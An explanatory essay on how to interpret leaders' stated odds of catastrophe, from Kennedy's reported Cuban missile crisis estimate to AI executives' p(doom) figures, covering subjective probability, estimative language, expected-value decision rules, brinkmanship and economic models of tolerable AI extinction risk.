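# Leaders' stated odds of catastrophe and what they then did

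## What a stated probability of catastrophe is

John F. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even, and he kept up his blockade of Cuba. In 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things with AI would go "really, really badly", and Anthropic kept building more capable models.

Leaders and their advisers have given odds of catastrophe for nuclear crises, invasions, new machines and now AI. People may read such a figure as an admission of recklessness or dismiss it as talk. Choosing between those readings requires some idea of what kind of claim the speaker was making and exactly which outcome the odds were for.

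### Degrees of belief

A figure like Amodei's is a subjective probability, a person's degree of belief that something will happen, expressed as a number. Degrees of belief are usually defined through betting, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which that person would as readily buy as sell a bet on it. For example, someone who would as readily buy as sell, for 25 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if AI goes really badly has a degree of belief of 25%.

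The betting test has known weaknesses, and catastrophe makes some of them worse. People may refuse to bet, or bet insincerely. They may also name one price for buying a bet and another for selling it, which suggests a vague belief better expressed as a range. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. Nobody could have collected on it, so the price of such a bet has little to do with the odds. Some philosophers avoid this problem by asking what price a person regards as fair, whether or not any bet takes place. This preserves the definition, but an observer then has to rely on the person's word.

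Insurers and weather forecasters can also count past cases. On the frequency view, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens. This works well for dice but badly for events that happen once. A coin tossed only once lands heads in either all of its tosses or none, whatever its bias. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. Richard von Mises, a leading defender of the frequency view, accepted the consequence and held that "probability of death" means nothing when it refers to one person. Counting a wider class of events does not solve the problem, because one event belongs to many classes. The missile crisis was a confrontation between superpowers, a naval blockade and a dispute over missile bases, and the frequency of war may differ among those classes.

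The outcome also provides little evidence about which probability was right. Suppose one historian puts the odds of war in 1962 at one in three and another at one in a thousand. Peace then had a probability of about 67% on the first estimate and 99.9% on the second, so the fact that war didn't happen favours the second by a ratio of only about three to two.

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Shendruk (2026) calls it "a hunch with a percent sign". A forecast of rain is based on physics and centuries of records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on a century of accidents, but human extinction by AI has no such baseline. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the figure at 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess,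 according to Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

That seems right as a description of where these numbers come from, but it does not make them meaningless. A subjective probability measures a hunch, and a person with a 10% hunch of disaster has reason to behave differently from a person with a hunch of one in a million. But the subjective view gives no assurance that the hunch is a good one. In its strictest form, it requires only that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another and change in a set way as evidence comes in, and someone can meet both requirements while believing absurd things.

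People's probability estimates are usually judged by calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on each of 200 days is well calibrated if it rains on about 20 of them. Judging calibration takes many forecasts with known results, but Kennedy had one missile crisis, and nobody has a track record on superintelligent AI. The same people can be scored on questions that are answered sooner, but this assumes that their skill carries over to the slower ones.

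An observer can also look at what a leader did. Economists use the term revealed preference for what a person's choices imply about their beliefs and values, but a choice reflects both at once. A householder who turns down flood insurance may think a flood unlikely, or may think the house hardly worth insuring. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey showed in 1926 how to work out both a person's probabilities and how much they value each outcome from a rich enough set of consistent preferences. A leader's decision in a crisis is only one choice, and going ahead is compatible with a sincere 25% or a sincere 1%, depending on what the leader hoped to gain and what seemed likely to happen otherwise.

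### Six questions to ask of the number

Even a sincere and careful estimate means little unless the reader knows which event it covers, over what period and on what condition, when and to whom the person stated it, and who recorded it.

The event is often the vaguest part of a stated probability of catastrophe. Axios' *Amodei on AI* reports that the journalist Jim VandeHei asked Amodei on stage in September 2025 for his p(doom), which Axios explained as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term and gave a 25% chance of things going really badly and a 75% chance of things going really well. Those add up to 100% and leave no room for a middling future, which suggests a rough split between good and bad outcomes more than an estimate of extinction. Scribner notes that some speakers use "doom" to mean that everyone dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation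 or the loss of human control over society.

Retellings of a stated probability can change or drop the period it covers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act on human goals), wrote on the social network X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Shendruk quoted the post accurately but a few lines later restated it as a chance of destruction by 2030. The Irish Times' headline, *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), also gives 2030, and CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), gives no date. The 2030 date probably came from the post Hubinger was answering, whose author had written "by the end of the decade". If the risk is the same every year, moving a 10% chance from ten years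 to the end of 2030 more than doubles the annual risk, from about 1% to about 2.4%.

The opening summary of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, also added a condition to Hubinger's estimate. It gives the 10% as the chance "without proper safeguards", but Hubinger's post, which the article prints in full, sets no such condition. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 2% with good safeguards and 20% without them, and that good safeguards are as likely as not. The overall chance is then 11%. Any of these three figures could honestly be given as the odds of catastrophe, so a leader deciding whether to go ahead needs to know which one is meant.

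A contemporaneous estimate is recorded before the outcome is known. A retrospective estimate is made afterwards, about how likely things had seemed or been, and is open to hindsight bias, the tendency to misremember earlier expectations once the outcome is known. Early in 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba. They judged that it had a "fair" chance of ultimate success, according to a chronology held by the A-Mark Foundation. The landing, at the Bay of Pigs, failed that April. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, later said that the Chiefs had considered the plan marginal but still wanted to try it. "Marginal" is less favourable than "fair", so either the Chiefs had been more doubtful all along than their written verdict showed, or the failure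 had changed how McNamara remembered their view.

People also adjust their stated odds to suit the audience. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose post Hubinger was answering, had just resigned from Anthropic and had earlier worked at OpenAI. According to Maxwell, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. The claim comes from one former employee, who named nobody. If it is accurate, people at AI companies give lower odds in public than in private, the opposite of what those who see the warnings as marketing suspect.

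Finally, whoever reports a leader's odds can affect how readers understand them. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser and speechwriter, published Kennedy's odds of one in three to even and wrote that the president had given them after the crisis was over. A Harvard Gazette article (2007) that also draws on Sorensen's memories gives the same odds but credits them to historians judging in hindsight. Anyone who saw the figure there would take it for a scholarly consensus rather than Sorensen's report of Kennedy's remark.

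### "Fair chance" and other words for odds

The Chiefs' "fair" is harder to interpret than any of these percentages because it is not a number. Governments have usually given odds in words, and the classic account of the problems this causes is by Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, which drafted forecasts for top US officials. *Words of Estimative Probability*, his 1964 essay for the agency's journal, begins with a March 1951 estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility".

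A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds, was startled. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. They had debated the sentence, approved it and sent it out without noticing that they disagreed.

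Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, set out to match the words to numbers. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, then saw that the evidence in intelligence work could not support such fine distinctions. On the second try they started from the numbers and kept five grades between impossibility and certainty.

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
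| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent kept the word "possible" off his scale. He reserved it for important things that might happen but that nobody could responsibly put odds on, and he wanted writers to use it without modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct". In complaining about p(doom), Shendruk is in effect asking to put AI extinction in that class.

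Kent's scale works less well for disasters than for ordinary forecasts. On it, Amodei's 25% is "probably not", and Kennedy's range runs from "probably not" to "chances about even". Kent noted in a footnote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that a writer who calls it "improbable" will sound far more dismissive than intended. His only remedy was to use a few more words.

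Officials went on using words partly because some of Kent's colleagues objected on principle to giving those words fixed definitions. Kent called these colleagues "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". One poet thought fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision. The poets could also point out that many readers would take away only the general drift, however carefully the writer chose words. Kent agreed that this was true and said he deplored it.

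Kent also described a less respectable motive. Estimators facing a hard judgment look for an expression that sounds definite but shifts the responsibility elsewhere, such as "serious possibility", or "apparently" and "reportedly", which leave it unclear who is doing the judging. Policymakers made this worse. When told that something was impossible to estimate, they would ask what the estimators were paid for or threaten to get the figure from people who knew less, and the estimators would give in and hedge. Amodei's exchange with VandeHei is somewhat similar, since Amodei dislikes the question but gives a number anyway.

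Copies of the chart went up on a few office walls, and CIA officers showed it on slides at the war colleges. Others laughed at it. Foster left, and Kent gave up the idea of printing the chart in the back of every estimate. According to an editor's note on a later copy of Kent (1964), the effort to put numbers on such judgments "did not prevail". The next article in the journal, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed how people understood the same vocabulary. It found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few of its equivalents, and much disagreement about the rest.

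## What a probability implies about a choice

Even if a leader's estimate is sincere and everyone agrees on the event it covers, it doesn't settle what the leader ought to do. The decision also depends on the gains from acting and the risk of holding back. Decision theorists usually compare options by expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

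Write pA for the probability of catastrophe if the leader acts, and pN for the probability if the leader does not. L is the loss that a catastrophe would bring, and B is the expected gain from acting, leaving the catastrophe aside. Acting carries an expected loss of pA × L and not acting one of pN × L, so acting is worthwhile if

B > (pA − pN) × L

The term in brackets is the risk difference, which is how much acting adds to the probability of catastrophe. Dividing both sides by L turns the rule into pA − pN < B/L. The ratio B/L is the risk threshold, the added risk below which the action is worth taking. A leader who values the gain at a hundredth of the loss has a risk threshold of 1%.

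The risk of acting matters to this choice only in comparison with the risk of not acting. A person can therefore state a very high risk and go ahead without contradiction if holding back looks nearly as dangerous. A leader should refuse even a one-in-a-thousand risk if the possible loss is large enough and holding back is safe.

### A blockade and an AI company

Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that a blockade has a one-in-three chance of starting a war that kills 100 million people. If leaving the enemy's missiles alone carries no risk of war, the blockade adds about 33 million expected deaths, and the leader needs a gain worth more than that. If leaving the missiles alone carries a one-in-four chance of the same war, the blockade adds a risk of one in twelve, or about 8 million expected deaths. A leader who values removing the missiles as highly as saving 10 million lives has a risk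 threshold of 10% for the added risk. That leader should call off the blockade in the first case and go ahead in the second, even though the chance of war under the blockade is one in three in both.

Doing nothing about the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 plausibly carried a risk. Kennedy worried that the Soviet Union would use them to force the Western powers out of West Berlin (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023, *We haven't got but one more day*). The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in fact planning an ultimatum over Berlin.

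Suppose the founder of an AI company puts the risk that AI kills everyone at 25% if the company exists. With 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of that risk is about 80 million expected deaths. If the founder thinks the risk would be 26% without the company, then the company prevents 80 million deaths in expectation, and going ahead is right even if it does no other good. If the founder thinks the risk would be 24% without it, the company causes 80 million deaths in expectation, and only a very large gain could justify it. The founder's stated p(doom) is 25% in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the founder thinks the company raises or lowers the risk.

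Nobody can estimate to within two percentage points what the risk would be without one particular company. The founder's money and reputation also depend on the answer being 26%.

The argument that others would build it anyway is a claim about pN. Let r be the chance that rivals build equally powerful AI if the company stays out, and d the risk of catastrophe if they do, so that pN = r × d. Suppose pA is still 25%. If rivals are as careful as the company, d is also 25%, and the company adds risk unless rivals are certain to go ahead. At r = 80%, for example, pN is 20% and the company adds five points. If rivals are less careful and d is 30%, the company lowers the risk as long as r is above about 83%. The argument therefore requires rivals to be nearly certain to succeed or clearly more dangerous. It also requires that the company's entry not make them hurry, since any risk from that counts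 toward pA.

The argument also reduces B. Rivals who would have built the dangerous technology anyway would also have delivered most of its cures and economic growth, so the founder can't count those as gains from the company's existence. B then includes only what the company does better or sooner than its rivals, plus the founder's private rewards.

Suppose that ten companies all reason this way. Each correctly believes that the other nine will continue and that dropping out alone would barely change the risk, so all ten continue and the risk is 25%. If all ten stopped, it would be zero. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare the AI race to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing course alone, with no credible agreement available to reach a better outcome. They add that an agreement inside the United States would fail if China and others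 did not join. So "others would build it anyway" can be true for each founder without giving a government, or a group of governments, a reason to let all ten continue.

### What going ahead reveals

If a leader follows the rule, a decision to go ahead shows only that their risk difference was below their risk threshold. This makes it hard to separate the leader's beliefs from their values, which economists call an identification problem. The four imaginary founders below all go ahead.

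| Founder's view | Risk with the company | Risk without it | Founder's risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is nearly safe | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| The company makes AI safer | 25% | 26% | 0% |
| The company adds a little risk | 25% | 24% | 2% |
| The prize is worth a gamble | 25% | 0% | 30% |

A sincere statement of 25% rules out the first founder but doesn't distinguish between the other three, who differ about what would happen without the company and how much the gains are worth. Asking founders what the risk would be if their company stopped would help more than asking again for their p(doom). A founder who put the risk at 25% with the company and zero without it, and carried on, would have to value the gain at more than a quarter of the loss of everyone alive.

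The inference also fails if the leader isn't following the rule. People carry on out of ambition or habit, and some may state odds they don't believe.

### When the risk is the point

In brinkmanship, a leader deliberately creates a shared risk of disaster to make an opponent give way, whereas the risks discussed so far were unwanted side effects of a leader's choice. The American economist Thomas Schelling explained the logic in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would also destroy the country that made it. Schelling (1980) pointed out that a threat of possible war is easier to believe, provided that the final decision is partly out of the threatener's hands. If one person in a rowing boat says "Row, or I'll drown us both", the other will not believe it, but rocking the boat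 is more persuasive because it might tip over by accident.

A government can't create a risk of all-out war with words alone. Schelling wrote that it can't just announce that it was 2% ready for such a war yesterday and is 7% ready today. It has to do something that leaves both sides less sure of keeping control.

The risk also has to be small. When the aim is to make an opponent undo something already done, the danger starts at once and continues until the opponent complies, so too large a risk may lead to disaster before the opponent has time to act. Schelling's example was a 1% risk of enormous disaster for each week of defiance, which adds up to nearly 10% after ten weeks. He added that surviving such a gamble doesn't show that it was safe.

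Dixit, Skeath and Reiley (2015) applied this reasoning to the missile crisis in *Brinkmanship*, a chapter of their textbook *Games of Strategy*. In their model, the United States doesn't know whether the Soviet leadership is soft or hard-line. They scored each outcome for each side, and called the scores "very rough guesswork".

| Outcome | United States | Soft Soviets | Hard-line Soviets |
|---|---|---|---|
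| US accepts the missiles | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Soviets withdraw | 1 | −4 | −8 |
| Nuclear war | −10 | −8 | −4 |

If the United States threatens certain war, soft Soviets withdraw, because withdrawal is worth −4 to them and war −8, but hard-liners prefer war to humiliation and defy the threat. If p is the chance that the Soviets are hard-line, the threat has an expected value to the United States of −10p + (1 − p), or 1 − 11p. This is better than accepting the missiles, which is worth −2, only if p is below 3/11, or about 27%.

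Brinkmanship replaces certain war with a chance of war, q, if the Soviets defy the threat. With probability 1 − q, the United States backs down. The threat must be risky enough that soft Soviets do worse by defying it than by withdrawing. Defiance is worth 2 − 10q to them and withdrawal is worth −4, so q must be above 60%. The threat must also be safe enough for the United States to accept, which requires q < 0.375(1 − p)/p, where p is the probability that the Soviets are hard-line. If p is above about 38%, no value of q meets both conditions and the United States should give in.

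If there is a one-in-three chance that the Soviets are hard-liners (p = 1/3), the smallest threat that works carries a 60% chance of nuclear war if they defy it (q = 60%). Only hard-liners defy it, so the overall chance of nuclear war is a third of 60%, or 20%. A president who accepted these scores would knowingly run that risk, and the decision rule would justify it.

That conclusion depends heavily on rating nuclear war as only five times as bad as leaving the missiles in Cuba. If war is instead scored at −100 for the United States, the same calculation rules out brinkmanship once the chance of hard-liners exceeds about 5%.

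Dixit, Skeath and Reiley read Kennedy's "between one out of three and even" as his estimate of p, the chance that the Soviets were hard-line, but his reported words were about the chance of war. With the scores in their textbook, no threat worth making carries an overall chance of war above 27%, so a president who expected one in three should have accepted the missiles. Perhaps Kennedy minded the missiles more than the scores reflect, or thought that accepting them also risked war, which is not included in the model. He may also not have been acting on that number. His decision fits all three explanations.

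In practice, a leader knows neither p nor q exactly, and the textbook advises starting with something quite safe and raising the risk in steps until one side reaches its limit. Disaster may come before either side realises how close it is. In their 2023 study, Dixit and colleagues modelled this as a 13-day contest in which each side can hold out or concede every day and neither knows how much the other fears war. They set the daily risk of disaster at 1% at first, raised it to about 20% in the middle to match Kennedy's reported estimates, and raised it sharply in the last days. The cumulative risk came to nearly 60%. Since Kennedy's odds went into the model, this figure isn't independent evidence that they were right.

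The study also has the identification problem, since leaders who fear war little and leaders who think it unlikely will both hold out. Both leaders held out so long that, in the model, they must have been unusually tough, fearing war less than most leaders would. But Dixit and colleagues note that both sides may instead have underestimated the risk until the near-collisions of the last two days.

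### How much risk faster growth could justify

The usual argument for accepting risk from AI is that the technology could make everyone much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a chance of extinction this gain could justify. He assumes there is no risk of extinction without AI, so pN is zero and the whole risk counts against going ahead.

In Jones's simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as the growth rate exceeds the annual risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of an American's life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so that value is roughly six. Six times 1% is 6%, which is less than 10%, so the AI should run. As people get richer, however,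 extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, the AI should stop.

How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, the number economists use to measure how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. At a risk aversion of 1, known as logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The AI then runs for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches about one in three. At 2, well-being cannot rise above a fixed ceiling, however rich people become. The AI then runs for four and a half years, consumption rises by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, nobody should switch the AI on in either case. Jones says he made up both annual risks, so these results show how the trade-off behaves but do not estimate the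 actual danger.

In his second model, AI is a single gamble. The cutoff is the risk threshold from the decision rule, where B is the improvement in everyone's welfare and L is the whole value of the future that extinction would destroy. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| What AI brings if it goes well | Risk aversion 1.01 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
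|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |

In Jones's model, even infinite wealth justifies little risk of extinction when well-being has a ceiling. Longer lives justify much more risk because they directly offset the risk of death. A 25% chance of extinction would be acceptable only if people had nearly logarithmic utility or if AI also halved the death rate. So on Jones's account, an AI leader who accepts such odds on behalf of the public is relying more on medicine than on growth. Jones notes that the model leaves out the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk.

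In a paper first posted in 2025, Growiec and Prettner reach far more cautious results. They calculate what risk of immediate extinction an imaginary planner acting for everyone would accept if AI raised growth to 30% a year and the planner discounted future welfare by 3% a year. With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts a 45% risk. This falls to 0.28% at a risk aversion of 1.5 and about 0.001% at 2.

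The 0.001% figure is thousands of times smaller than Jones's 4.9%, mostly because of an assumption about how well off people already are. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to survive, and their results fit a starting level of about 47,000 times subsistence. At a risk aversion of 2, this puts people today within a few thousandths of one per cent of the ceiling on well-being, so they have almost nothing left to gain. It also makes a year of life worth some 47,000 years of consumption. Jones uses six, based on the risks people take for money. Jones's six is much easier to believe, so the 0.001% deserves little weight. In both papers, the tolerable risk falls steeply once well-being has a ceiling.

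Growiec and Prettner also show that people with the same p(doom) can expect quite different gains. They split the estimate into the chances that AI able to do all human work arrives, that it takes over, that its goals are bad from the start, and that its goals go wrong later. Setting all four chances to 50% gives a p(doom) of 19%. Making arrival certain and setting the others to 30%, 30% and 50% gives 20%. A forecaster using the first set sees an even chance that the technology never arrives and so brings no gains. A forecaster using the second set would report almost the same odds but could reasonably make the opposite choice.

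### Whose losses count

The decision rule doesn't specify whose gains and losses go into B and L, so a founder who counts only their own can follow it and still do enormous harm. Jones takes $10 million as a typical value for the life of a 40-year-old American, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of death or accept for taking them. By that measure, one added percentage point of extinction risk costs a founder who counts only their own life $100,000, far less than a successful AI company would bring them. Applied to 8 billion people, the same measure gives $800 trillion, roughly seven times the world's yearly output. Most people could not afford to pay as much for safety as Americans do, but even a tenth of that total would far exceed any company's profits.

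The acceptable risk also depends on how much a planner discounts the welfare of future people. At a 3% discount rate and with logarithmic utility, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept certain extinction in exchange for 30% growth, provided that extinction came at least 42 years after AI took control. Most people would reject that bargain, which is a reason to distrust the discounting. In Jones's model, if AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does, because extinction would destroy an endless future. But if AI also halves the death rate, a low discount rate can push the acceptable risk above 90%, since every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. This last result comes from adding up years of life across all generations, and people who think that extinction is worse than the sum of individual deaths will reject it too.

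Jones's planner treats a certainty that 10% of people die the same as a 10% chance that everyone does, because each person's risk of death is the same. Growiec and Prettner give an evolutionary reason for treating extinction as worse. Children can survive a parent who takes a fatal risk, but extinction kills the children too.

People alive today would also disagree about the gamble. In Jones's first model, with a risk aversion of 2 and an annual extinction risk of 2%, people should want the AI switched on only if they consume less than about 86% of the American average. By that reasoning the heads of AI companies, who are rich, should be among the most cautious people. Growiec and Prettner judge from these leaders' careers and public appearances that they are exceptionally willing to take existential risks, and add that competition may make them feel forced to. Perhaps a place in history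 doesn't lose its appeal as quickly as money does. If the decision is left to a few such people, they could commit humanity to a gamble that the average person would refuse.

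## The odds reported after the Cuban missile crisis

Kennedy's estimate of "one in three to even" has become the standard figure for the missile crisis, and game theorists have built models around it. He gave it after the danger had passed, and nearly everyone else who has put odds on the crisis also did so afterward.

On the morning of 16 October 1962, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy told Kennedy that a U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*. Kennedy gathered a group of advisers, soon known as the ExComm (the Executive Committee of the National Security Council), who argued in secret for a week over whether to bomb, invade or blockade the island. On 22 October he announced on television that the United States would not let the missiles stay and that the navy would stop any more weapons from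 arriving.

The blockade did not remove the missiles already in Cuba, and Soviet crews kept working on them. On Saturday 27 October, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 over the island and killed its pilot, while American forces prepared to attack within days. On Sunday, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to take American missiles out of Turkey.

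### Sorensen's sentence

Kennedy's odds come from Theodore Sorensen's 1965 biography *Kennedy* (p. 705, as cited in Hellman's 2022 *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*). According to Sorensen, Kennedy later said that the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war had seemed to him at the time to be "somewhere between one out of three and even". He gave this estimate after the crisis, but within 13 months of it, since he died in November 1963.

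In that sentence, Sorensen doesn't date the remark or say who else heard it. Kennedy secretly taped many of the ExComm's discussions, but no recording contains the figure. On one tape, he tells congressional leaders that invading Cuba would be "one hell of a gamble". Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, quotes the gamble comment in a 1997 review of books on the crisis.

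The odds also cover less than most people who repeat them realise. Kennedy was speaking of war, which might have stayed conventional. He was also speaking of what the Soviets would choose to do, so the figure may not include a war that started by accident. He stated no condition, so he may have meant the odds of war under the blockade, or the odds that the Soviets would fight if the United States went on to attack Cuba.

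### What the others remembered

Bundy's figure is at least 33 times lower. In *Danger and Survival* (1988), his history of nuclear decisions, he put the risk at one in 100 and added that it "can be very small indeed and still much too large for comfort". He explained his reasoning early in 1989 in the Los Angeles Times' *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents*. He thought the risk of nuclear war had been greater during the crisis than at any time before or since, but that it was still fairly small because Kennedy and Khrushchev both understood painfully well what a nuclear exchange would do.

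Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, gave no number, but in *Blundering into Disaster* (1986) he recalled fearing on the Saturday that he "might never live to see another Saturday night". Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, wrote in his memoir *Thirteen Days* that the expectation that day was "a military confrontation by Tuesday".

Other members of the ExComm thought the danger had been slight. *On the Brink* (1989), by James Blight and David Welch, draws on a 1987 conference of veterans and scholars of the crisis. In it Douglas Dillon, who had been treasury secretary, says that "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange". Paul Nitze, then an assistant secretary of defense, and Maxwell Taylor, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also thought that American nuclear superiority had kept the risk small.

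According to the superiority argument, Khrushchev was bound to back down before a nuclear war started because he knew he would lose it far more completely than Kennedy would. Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* (2012) puts the United States at about 177 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union at perhaps 20 to 44, though Washington believed at the time that the Soviets had about 75. In a first salvo, the Americans could have launched about 3,000 nuclear weapons of all kinds and the Soviets about 250.

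But 250 nuclear weapons would still have been a catastrophe for the United States. Nuclear superiority can also make war more likely, because a government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has a reason to fire them early. Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, feared an American invasion and urged Khrushchev to use his missiles before he lost them.

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who worked on the crisis for the Pentagon and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, remembered higher odds from the same circle. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he mentions "Nitze's one in ten" and says the real danger on the last weekend was greater. Milan's blog post *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis* reproduces the passage. If Ellsberg reported him correctly, Nitze either lowered his estimate over the years or considered one in ten a small risk.

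| Speaker | Year stated | Event | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| John F. Kennedy, reported by Sorensen | 1962 or 1963, published 1965 | The Soviets go all the way to war | One in three to even |
| Robert Kennedy | By 1968, published 1969 | Military confrontation by Tuesday 30 October | "The expectation" |
| Robert McNamara | 1986 | Not living to see another Saturday | A fear, with no number |
| Douglas Dillon | 1987 | Nuclear exchange | No "real risk" |
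| Paul Nitze and Maxwell Taylor | 1987 | Nuclear war | Small, with no number |
| McGeorge Bundy | 1988 | Nuclear war | One in 100 |
| Robert McNamara | 1992 | Nuclear war if the United States had invaded Cuba | 99% |
| Paul Nitze, reported by Ellsberg | Published 2017 | Nuclear war | One in ten |
| Daniel Ellsberg | 2017 | All-out war, on the last weekend | More than one in ten |
| Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor who took no part | 2022 | Full-scale nuclear war in a crisis like that of 1962 | More than 10% |

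Some of the disagreement comes from the speakers giving odds for different events. Kennedy gave odds for war and Bundy for nuclear war. But the two men also disagreed about the danger, since both could be right only if 2% or 3% of wars between the superpowers over Cuba would have turned nuclear, and few of the people in the table would accept that. According to the Harvard Gazette, Sorensen told an audience at Harvard in 2007 that an American attack would have led each side to retaliate in turn "until there was nothing left of either country".

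Bundy and Dillon both thought the risk was small, but for nearly opposite reasons. Dillon thought the Soviets would give way because they were so much weaker, which is an argument for building more missiles and pressing harder in the next crisis. Bundy thought both leaders would avoid a war that neither could survive in any useful sense. He considered Dillon's way of thinking dangerous, and told the Los Angeles Times that it was disturbing to think about bombs the way people think about battleships.

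### How Kennedy's figure changed

Kennedy's odds have changed in almost every respect since 1965, though the digits have mostly survived.

The event that Kennedy's odds referred to was the first thing to grow in the retelling. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, opened his influential 1969 article *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* by imagining the deaths of 100 million Americans, over 100 million Russians and millions of Europeans. He then gave Kennedy's figure as the president's estimate of "the probability of disaster". A reader would naturally take this to mean that Kennedy had put the chance of 200 million deaths at one in three or more, but Sorensen's sentence doesn't mention a death toll.

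By 1997 the reported odds were explicitly for nuclear war. Blanton wrote that Kennedy had later estimated them at one in three, but Blanton left out the upper half of the range. He put this figure next to Bundy's estimate of one in 100, as though Kennedy and Bundy had answered the same question.

In 2007 the Harvard Gazette credited the odds to historians instead, and added a toll of 100 million deaths. Allison introduced the event that the article describes, so that figure may have been half of his own toll.

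*The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50* (Allison, 2012) also changed the date of the estimate, saying that Kennedy thought the chance of war was between one in three and even "during the standoff". This is a fair reading of what Kennedy said he had felt, but it makes a later recollection look like an estimate made at the time. This change matters more than the others because Kennedy could have gone ahead in spite of those odds only if he had them in mind during the crisis.

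None of these writers seems to have meant to mislead. Each shortened the sentence a little, which made it more dramatic or more authoritative. Dixit, Skeath and Reiley instead treated the same odds as the chance that the Soviet leadership was hard-line.

### Warheads and submarines

The Americans who took part in the crisis didn't know about some of its worst dangers. Between 1987 and 1992, Blight and his colleague janet Lang brought together American, Soviet and eventually Cuban veterans of the crisis. The Soviets disclosed that they had sent tactical nuclear weapons to Cuba, short-range arms meant for use against an invading army. The Harvard Gazette put the number at nine missiles, while Allison put it at 100 weapons, which the local commander could have fired without further codes or orders from Moscow.

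Washington knew about some of the launchers, but the warheads were a surprise. In November 1962 the director of the CIA warned Kennedy that several kinds of Soviet short-range missile were still in Cuba (Coleman, *The Missiles of November, December, January, February*). Sorensen recalled in Time that the Joint Chiefs had been wrong when they assured Kennedy that Cuba had no nuclear warheads.

McNamara told reporters in 1992 that if the United States had invaded, there was a 99% probability that nuclear war would have begun. How much this adds to the overall risk depends on how likely an invasion was. If the chance of invasion was one in ten, the tactical warheads alone put the risk of nuclear war at about 10%. If Kennedy was very unlikely to order one, they add very little. Even if nothing else could have started a nuclear war, Bundy's estimate of one in 100 could be right only if the chance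 of an invasion was about 1% or less.

The evidence is mixed on whether the leaders would have chosen war. Allison says the United States had scheduled an air strike and invasion for the third week of the confrontation. Blanton describes Kennedy as determined to avoid such an attack, and notes that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state in 1962, revealed in 1987 that Kennedy had been willing to propose a public exchange of the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. Ellsberg thinks both leaders were bluffing and meant to back off if they had to. If he is right, the chance of a deliberate war was much lower than one in three.

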